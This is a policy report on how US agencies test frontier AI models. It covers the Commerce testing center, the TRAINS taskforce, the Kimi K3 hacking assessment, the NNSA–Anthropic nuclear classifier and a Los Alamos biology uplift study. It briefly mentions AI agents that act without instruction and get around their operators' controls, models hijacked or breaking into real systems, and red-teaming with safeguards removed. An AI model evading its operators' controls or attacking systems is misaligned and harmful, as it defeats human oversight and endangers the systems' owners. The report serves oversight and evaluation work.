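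The members planned to jointly develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks and hold red-teaming exercises. Their work would cover nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, infrastructure and conventional military risks, among others. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent an applied psychologist and the head of its generative AI program, who expected to examine models before their release and advise on which safeguards the models might need, according to PNNL (2024).

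Little of what the taskforce has done since is public. In slides for a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) said one of the taskforce's goals was to distribute findings to "key partners" in the government's national security community. Neither the slides nor the original announcement, which NIST updated in May 2026, names a finished joint assessment, benchmark or exercise. The slides mention published work on Chinese models and on the hijacking of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but NIST credits it to the Commerce center. The taskforce may have produced a good deal that only officials with clearances can read, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has, which makes it difficult to hold TRAINS to account for its results.

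### Gaps between the lead agencies

The memorandum included loss of control, under the term "system autonomy", among the risks that the Commerce center's voluntary, unclassified tests would cover. The center's first tests were to check whether a model could carry out malicious behavior by itself or automate the building of other dangerous models. The memorandum required the NSA to develop classified tests for cyber risks and the Energy Department to develop them for nuclear risks, but no agency had to do so for autonomy. The center also had to write guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but the guidance was not required to cover autonomy.

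This gap was smaller than it looks, because much of the knowledge needed to test for loss of control is public and secrecy would add little. But no agency was assigned specifically to that hazard. Eight agencies had a general instruction to "prioritize research" on safe and trustworthy AI, and none of them led the work. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each could reasonably hope that one of the other seven would do the difficult part.

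No agency was specifically responsible for risks that involved more than one hazard, either. Suppose a model could help an attacker take over the control system of a plant that stores toxic chemicals. The result would be a chemical disaster, but the model might still pass the chemical tests if it could not help make chemical weapons. The NSA's testers might find its hacking skills unremarkable because they were not thinking about chemical plants. The Commerce center was best placed to notice the combination, since it received everyone's results and chaired TRAINS. It and the Energy Department each had to send the President an annual report through the National Security Adviser, but the memorandum did not direct anyone to combine the two reports.

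Biden created the AI National Security Coordination Group to harmonize policy on AI within the government's own national security systems. The chief AI officers of the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence chaired it jointly. Its eleven founding members did not include the Commerce Department.

The scheme's greatest weakness was that no agency gained the power to stop a release. Testing was voluntary, and the Commerce center's first round was expressly "subject to private sector cooperation". If an agency found a serious danger, the center could inform the developer and recommend a remedy. The Energy Department could recommend corrective action to the President, which might have carried more weight if a model revealed Restricted Data. A developer warned of a biological or cyber danger could disagree and release the model anyway.

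Biden could not easily have filled this gap by memorandum, since new powers have to come from Congress. But he could build capability in the agencies that already had the relevant knowledge and require them to report to him. The Energy Department came close to being a responsible body for assessing nuclear risk. It had expert staff and a duty to answer to the President, but it still needed developers to hand over their models.

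### The revocation and the case for it

Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 hours after his inauguration on January 20, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The repeal was one item in a much longer order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Three days later he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the next steps.

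The administration mainly argued that Biden's order would hold back American companies. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", with requirements that would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. In the second order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump added that the United States had become a leader through free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and that to stay ahead it needed AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order had included equity and civil rights among its guiding principles.

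The argument that Biden's order burdened companies fits some parts of it much better than others. Most of its safety provisions applied to agencies, and companies could ignore them. The reporting duty did burden companies, since it had no end date and Commerce could change its scope. For companies that could afford to use 10^26 operations on one model, the paperwork was probably a small part of the cost, but they could reasonably worry about what rules might follow. Biden had asked for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models, and for steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure. Trump's second order does not identify any requirement that had slowed a company down, and it left his advisers to look for them.

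When the reporting duty ended, the government lost its only standing source of mandatory information about models in training. The official category of dual-use foundation models, the computing thresholds and the agencies' unfinished assignments ended too. Completed work was not automatically undone, but Trump's advisers had to review every action taken under the old order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. Until those changes were final, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed.

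The revoking order gave the National Security Adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to withdraw. The AI memorandum remained in effect for another 16 months, but it relied on the order Trump had revoked to define many of its key terms, and the deadlines for its tests arrived under an administration that had rejected the policy behind them.

### What the AI Action Plan reassigned

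Trump's second order also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for AI. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. NIST quoted many of them in its March 2026 slides and counted more than 25 that named the agency.

The most important for assessing models was an instruction to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations". NIST's slides place both the Commerce center's tests for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and the TRAINS Taskforce under this item. The plan therefore gave the center a new mandate for much of the work it had been doing under Biden. Other items had NIST:

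- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
- publish guidelines so that federal agencies could evaluate AI systems themselves
- evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points
- help to write security standards for AI data centers, in a group led by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST itself
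- convene a consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI

None of the assignments in the slides restores Biden's requirement that companies report to Commerce. Evaluating Chinese models for propaganda was also a new kind of task, because it concerned the content of a foreign model's answers as well as the harm the model might enable. The data center standards, however, addressed model theft, which Biden's order had mostly handled by having companies describe their own security. If the agencies write good standards and companies adopt them, the standards could protect models better than reports to Commerce would have.

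Recommendations are also weaker than orders. The memorandum had given the NSA 120 days to develop a particular test, and the White House could check whether it had. NIST has to update evaluations only "as necessary", so it can decide when to do so.

### What is still in force

Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single vendors.

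The lead-agency table therefore no longer applies, and the public text of the new memorandum does not replace it. The memorandum covers AI that national security agencies develop, buy or use. It gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3, 2026 to submit standard methods for testing these systems. It also required them and the Energy Department to seek partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. These partnerships could include joint red-team exercises. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who had both received Biden's. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may give more detail on who tests for which hazard.

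In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, two former officials give separate assessments and disagree about how much has changed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body for voluntary tests with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in AI policy for the national security agencies. Horowitz has a good case on the government's own AI, since both presidents made commanders and agency heads answerable for how it is used. But the tests the Pentagon runs before buying a system can't replace tests of how the public version could help a terrorist. A buyer mainly wants to know whether the system will work, and can always choose another one.

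The main exception to this focus on the government's own AI is cybersecurity. Three days before the new memorandum, Trump signed the June 2 order, which includes a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association (Klare, 2026), treats the two documents together as a sign of a more cautious approach. But that caution is uneven across hazards, since neither nuclear nor biological risk has such a threshold.

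TRAINS has outlasted the order and probably the memorandum it was created to carry out, and the Commerce center that chairs it has been renamed. According to NIST, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, and nothing in the new memorandum's public text abolishes it. It can continue as long as the center wants to chair it and the other agencies keep sending people, but no public presidential directive now requires them to.

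## The Commerce Department's testing center

The center that chairs TRAINS has had three names since late 2023, and it has little more legal basis than the taskforce. It is the main government body that tests AI models before their release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, but developers give it their models voluntarily and the White House has intervened in what it publishes.

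### Three names

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies agreed to give the Biden administration voluntary access to new models before release. The government wanted to test whether the models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves without human help. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England around November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute to design and run the tests. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, recounts this history in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025).

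Reich doubts that the companies needed much persuading. They knew that people could misuse their models, and government tests let them say that someone else had checked them. The tests might also reduce their liability if something went badly wrong.

Congress had neither authorized nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change" from its own budget. Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House to be the first director in February 2024, and several more people joined in April. Reich cost the government nothing because Stanford lent him to the department under a law that lets universities and foundations pay for full-time federal employees.

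In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had never had the power to regulate, so the complaint fit Biden's wider policy better than the institute itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the center had seemed likely to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration but continued to test models.

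ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes Trump's order that executive agencies use "super intelligence" in official communications. NIST had retitled its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the afternoon of September 30, 2026. Because of the order, the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by mid-October.

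### Why the center is in a standards institute

The Commerce Department's center can run tests and publish the results, but it cannot require developers to act on them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) contrasts AI, where companies volunteer for testing, with cars, where a single federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards.

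Reich's account suggests why the Biden administration accepted this limit. The science of testing was immature. Each company made up its own exercises, called them red teaming and described them on its website, and nobody could compare the results. NIST specializes in measurement, so it was well suited to develop tests that others could repeat. Reich also thinks lawmakers need technical experts before they can write workable rules. For example, Congress could require digital watermarks on AI output, but engineers would have to define what counts as a watermark. The institute's job was to inform policymakers, who could then decide whether to regulate.

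There were probably practical reasons as well. Creating a new regulator would have required a law, and a developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model with scientists who can't fine it.

The disadvantage is that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the center's staff, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A company could also overstate what a good test result means. Reich worried that people would come to see the institute as a safety certification agency, and says its staff took pains to deny that it was one. They tested for a few specific dangers and had no view on a model's ordinary uses.

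NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's current mandate. The center can make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, lead unclassified tests for national security risks, and help industry write voluntary standards, but it has no power to compel. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

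The mandate directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, it does not mention loss of control. The words "such as" allow the center to work on that risk, and it does. On October 16, 2026, it published guidance with the NSA and CISA on AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But the mandate doesn't require the center to test for loss of control, so it could stop.

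### How an evaluation works

The center needs an agreement with the developer before it can test an unreleased American model. Reich says the agreement covers how staff get access to the model and when they may share what they learn. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and on May 5, 2026, the center announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The center also said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing".

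The developer then provides the model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks the public version for working attack code and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguard, but not whether the model could write the code for someone who got past it. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that, for example, hardly anyone outside the government can measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* quotes him as saying that the government has not used the center to its fullest potential.

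The testers give the model tasks and score the results. They may include people from other agencies, who also give feedback through TRAINS. Scoring is harder when the model is an agent that takes many steps by itself. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told AP that earlier methods checked only the final result. An agent might book the correct flight but make a huge mistake along the way, which evaluators would miss unless they looked at every step. He said nobody yet has a standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

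The center then shares information with the developer, which can improve the model or leave it as it is. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful this private work is. Transformer looked at the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the center's UK counterpart but none to the center. The center may have found nothing new, or the companies may have chosen not to mention what it found.

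The center does not have to publish its evaluations. Under its original name, it announced a joint pre-deployment evaluation with the UK institute, but its recent public assessments have concentrated on Chinese models. In April 2026, for example, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The center can test such a model and publish the results without the developer's cooperation or consent.

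### The evaluation of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The US center and the UK institute jointly tested the model's hacking ability and released their results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model was then available only through a hosted service, and the hosting setup limited the tests they could run.

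They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Crashing the program counts as partial progress. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

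In the other test, "The Last Ones", the model attacks a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable models tested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
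| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking in June. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of the network attack on average.

The center also combines test results into a single score for each model, using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to put students and questions on one scale. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of this method, a model with score s has a 1/(1 + 10^((d − s)/400)) chance of solving a task with difficulty d. It succeeds half the time when its score equals the difficulty, 91% of the time when its score is 400 points higher, and 99% of the time when its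 score is 800 points higher. Kimi K3's overall score is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

With only ten attempts, one success is also statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The gap in average steps is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because the average includes the failed attempts.

The comparison also measures the models' abilities rather than the products an attacker could get. The testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, but the public versions have them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and people who run a model from published weights can get around its safeguards. A criminal might therefore find Kimi K3, the weaker model, more useful. On the other hand, the simulated network had no active defenders, the model was not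 penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack. NIST rightly concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

A week earlier the center had published a broader study, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched an American model from the previous December in overall capability and one from February in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but may have been harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The full report also covers the finances of the model's developer, Z.ai, whose market value had risen from $7 billion in January to $65 billion in July. Financial analysis goes well beyond safety testing, but it fits the center's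 instruction to follow international competition in AI.

### Money and staff

AP puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, while Gold reports annual funding of less than $15 million and a staff of roughly 30. These figures are compatible, but they may not count the same money. AP says the center has about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million for the UK institute. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding, which implies a little over $13 million for the center if both ratios use the same UK figure. A basic allocation of $10 million plus a few million from elsewhere would fit all three accounts, but different budget years or exchange rates could also explain the gap.

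The center is small on any of these figures. With 30 people, it has about $330,000 to $500,000 per person to cover salaries, computing and other costs. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to AP. Companies rarely lobby to strengthen the bodies that examine them, but the request fits Reich's view that outside testing is in their interest.

Transformer reports that the center nonetheless has some of the best technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety. Gold describes Christiano as the center's former senior technical adviser, so he may have since left. An office this size depends heavily on a few such people, especially when it has no permanent director.

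### Lost directors and missing reports

The center lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and left after four days. AP reported that he was fired, while Hindustan Times reported that the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed his departure to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall had replaced him by May 5 and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, who was Arvind Raman in August, has served as acting director since then.

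The announcement of the May agreements stayed on the Commerce Department's website for less than a week. By the afternoon of Monday, May 11, the page showed an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold's sources say the White House asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and two of Transformer's sources said the center was still testing frontier models afterwards.

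Trump signed the order on June 2. About a week later, Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out the order. Gold's sources describe a wider ban on all communication with the public and on meetings with other agencies. That is hard to reconcile with the Hindustan Times report that the center was still coordinating with agencies. The restrictions may have changed over time, or the sources may have seen different parts of them.

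AP wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong, because the center published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and its incident guidance in October. A narrower complaint holds up better, since both July assessments were of Chinese models and included American ones only for comparison. NIST's incomplete list of recent releases shows no model assessment between Kimi K3 and the October guidance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real systems, which was good reason to want an official assessment of an American model.

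Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to AP. On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about a related problem, its unpredictable restrictions on access to advanced models. They asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days and called for a statutory testing framework, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Representative Ro Khanna wrote separately to Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. The administration can ignore such letters more easily than subpoenas, which Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue once their party takes control of Congress in January 2027.

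Much of the press reporting on the White House's role relies on anonymous sources. The table shows which parts of the 2026 record have firmer support.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Support |
|---|---|---|
| April | Burns leaves after four days | Several news organizations; unnamed officials for the link to the Anthropic feud |
| May 5 | Center announces three agreements, with Fall as director | The center's own release |
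| By May 11 | Announcement disappears | Reuters checked the website; unnamed sources for the White House's request |
| June | Officials tell the center to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| July 17 and 23 | Center publishes assessments of two Chinese models | NIST's website |
| August | Members of Congress ask about the missing reports | AP, without naming the members |
| Summer or early autumn | Fall resigns | AP, stated as fact |
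| October 12 | Press reports a plan to move three officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
| October 16 | Center publishes incident guidance with the NSA and CISA | The published document |
| By November 8 | Officials report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### Reporting to the White House

The October report came from the news website The Information, and CNA carried a Reuters summary of it. Three senior officials from the center were to move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. AP's account, which PBS News carried on November 8, mentions an informal arrangement with a White House office it does not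 identify. Both accounts may describe the same change. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

In November the administration replaced Cairncross, one of the two supervisors, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. If the arrangement is still in place, the center's officials may now answer to someone who had no part in setting it up.

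Critics told AP that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. If the center found that a leading American model gives serious help with a biological weapon, publishing the finding could embarrass the developer and an administration that wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The officials who want to avoid that embarrassment would be supervising the people who ran the test. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, sees a broader shift toward treating model safety as a national security matter, with more secrecy and less attention to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

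Others see an opportunity, because officials who work closer to the President might gain prominence and perhaps more money. The center lacked influence in June, when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It appears to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

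The center's fortunes did not improve after April, which weakens the case for more influence. If Lutnick did invite Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it then, they were already involved when the announcement disappeared, when the order to stop publishing came and when the administration largely bypassed the center over Mythos. No report so far mentions a budget increase. But critics can also overstate how much independence the center had to lose. Being formally part of the Commerce Department throughout these events did not protect its director or its reports.

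Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing has if companies are also setting up internal teams and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester doesn't rely on fees from the developer. However, it needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models, and the developer can refuse under the current agreements.

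## The national laboratories

The Commerce center has only about 30 people, so it depends on other agencies for specialist knowledge, most of all the Department of Energy. The department has more than 40,000 scientists and engineers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025). Its national laboratories can run tests that depend on secret knowledge, but they have little say over whether they test models or which ones.

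### Who owns, runs and pays for them

The federal government owns the laboratories, but contractors run all but one under management and operating contracts. Some contractors are universities. Stanford runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, for example, and the University of California is a partner in Triad National Security, the company that runs Los Alamos. Triad works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The NNSA also oversees Livermore and Sandia.

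This arrangement lets the government keep weapons work on its own guarded sites, where cleared staff can use Restricted Data. It also lets the contractors hire scientists outside the civil service pay scale.

Most of the laboratories' money comes from Congress through the department, which decides what each laboratory should spend it on. Other agencies can also pay for work. David Turk, then the deputy energy secretary, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the laboratories "work for all the other agencies", according to Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*. Each laboratory also has a small fund, Laboratory Directed Research and Development, for projects of its own choosing. Los Alamos used it for the biology study described below. A laboratory can therefore start a modest study by itself, but it would need the department's approval and money to test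 every major model, and it cannot force a developer to provide one.

### What they can test

The laboratories' advantage is greatest with nuclear weapons. The NNSA has a red team that studies how an AI model could help a terrorist group, or a country with an early weapons program, build a bomb. Its members need to know which steps are hard and which of the model's answers are wrong, and they need a place where they are allowed to write down the correct answers.

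As of September 2025, the department also operated the world's three fastest supercomputers, at its Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories. Rick Stevens, who leads computing research at Argonne, told the same Senate hearing that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and more than 100 in China. He said people could not check them all by hand, so he wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to do it.

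Even a powerful computer can score a million answers about weapons only if an expert has first defined what makes an answer dangerous. A laboratory also can't run a commercial model on its own computer unless the developer supplies the weights, so Stevens's idea suits open-weight models best.

The laboratories' advantage is smaller in biology and chemistry because much of the science is public. But they have working biology facilities, biodefense specialists with security clearances, and review boards for experiments on people, so they can study what someone with an AI model manages to do at a lab bench.

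### The 2024 agreement with Commerce

In the summer of 2024, the Department of Energy and NIST, representing the Commerce Department, signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* that set out who would test for what.

| Work | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to models | Leads negotiations with developers on behalf of both departments | No assigned role |
| Nuclear and radiological tests | Hears classified results if its staff have clearance and a need to know | Leads all tests, classified and unclassified |
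| Chemical and biological tests | Leads the unclassified tests | Performs classified and unclassified tests |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Leads the unclassified tests | No assigned role |
| Computing | May ask to use supercomputers and classified cloud systems | Makes its "best effort" to agree |

The two departments also intend to share their red-teaming methods and results "as appropriate". Commerce puts the Energy Department in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators.

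Commerce works through the Energy Department's program offices rather than instructing the laboratories directly, and laboratory staff take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA". For a classified biology test, Commerce would obtain the model, a program office would direct a laboratory to examine it, and the laboratory would report its findings to Commerce staff with clearance. Commerce would then have to tell the developer something useful without disclosing classified information. The work could stall at any of these steps, and no official is in charge of the whole process.

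The agreement's wording is also weaker on biology and chemistry than on nuclear tests. The Energy Department "leads" nuclear tests but only "performs" chemical and biological ones, and Commerce leads only those that are unclassified. Nobody is assigned to lead the classified chemical and biological tests, and Biden's national security memorandum didn't fill that gap a few months later. The agreement does name loss of control and puts Commerce in charge of unclassified tests for it, which goes further than the Commerce center's current mandate.

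The agreement creates no legal obligations and transfers no money, and each department pays its own costs as far as funds and staff allow. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice. The agreement lasts five years, so it should run until the summer of 2029 unless it is ended early. Biden's revoked order supplied much of the agreement's background, but the agreement's legal authority comes from older statutes, so the revocation did not end it automatically.

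The agreement also depends on officials who may leave their posts. It names one coordinator for each department, and Commerce's was Elizabeth Kelly, who no longer runs the center. Both departments remain free to make their own arrangements with companies, as the NNSA had already done with Anthropic, and this freedom may matter more with the center in turmoil.

### Nuclear weapons: the NNSA and Anthropic

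The NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA used what the NNSA had learned to build what Anthropic describes as a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. It is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

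The main obstacle was that neither side could show the other everything, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic used NNSA examples to generate harmful and benign synthetic prompts and ran them through it. NNSA staff compared the scores with the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

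The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall it labeled 96.2% correctly.

These are good results, but the test was easier than real use. Since there were no false alarms, all the errors were missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Harmful prompts are extremely rare in real traffic. If 10 conversations in a million were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 1,000, reviewers would receive about 1,000 false alarms along with nine or ten real cases. The test could easily have missed a false alarm rate that low. If Anthropic used a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier with that error rate would get all 80 right 92% of the time.

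The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons and the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running.

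The project probably needed both parties, because Anthropic's engineers could not have written the list of warning signs and the NNSA had no users to protect. The published evidence comes from Anthropic, whose account gives no findings from the year of red-teaming. Outsiders therefore know how well the filter scored but not how much dangerous knowledge the model had. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but each developer could decide whether to use it.

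On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a clash over AI safeguards, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Energy Department responded by reviewing its contracts with the company and its uses of the technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. It is unclear whether red-teaming a model counts as using it. The Commerce center kept its partnership with Anthropic, so the order did not end all government testing of Claude. But if the NNSA read the order strictly, its weapons scientists would have had to stop testing Claude, which the public could still use.

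### Biology: Los Alamos and OpenAI

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work with OpenAI to study "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 gave mild uplift on written tasks related to biological threats. The new study would test whether GPT-4o, which could handle images and speech, helped experts carry out standard procedures at a laboratory bench and fix what went wrong.

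The researchers changed the plan after trial runs in which volunteers found the video and voice features distracting and mostly relied on text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. In the final version, the researchers recruited novices and used o1, a text-based reasoning model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience had to insert a gene into common bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work is harmless but needs some of the same basic skills as more dangerous projects. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The task took three days,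 with each day's work depending on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try once more.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If ChatGPT made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded at once in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden part of any real difference.

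Romero-Severson and colleagues say clearly that their study was too small for statistically significant results, and they describe the results only as "consistent with" uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful in its publicity. Five months before the paper appeared, the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) presented the findings as showing ways in which AI "can uplift the skills of novice actors".

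The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such studies. The researchers conclude that the task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly do it. They recommend harder conditions, such as limited time or mislabeled samples, and separate stages, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. They also doubt that significance tests suit this kind of work, and would rather record exactly where people go wrong and how AI changes their mistakes. The red button is a good example of why such records are useful, because if novices depend on a model for instructions on particular machines, a developer could have the model refuse to give them.

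The researchers' argument against significance tests is less convincing if a government wants to use the result to hold back a release, because a developer that stands to lose money will ask whether the difference could be luck. The researchers do want larger groups. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, about 100 people should receive AI help, so that the study can pick up successes that happen 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one such success would be only about 63%.

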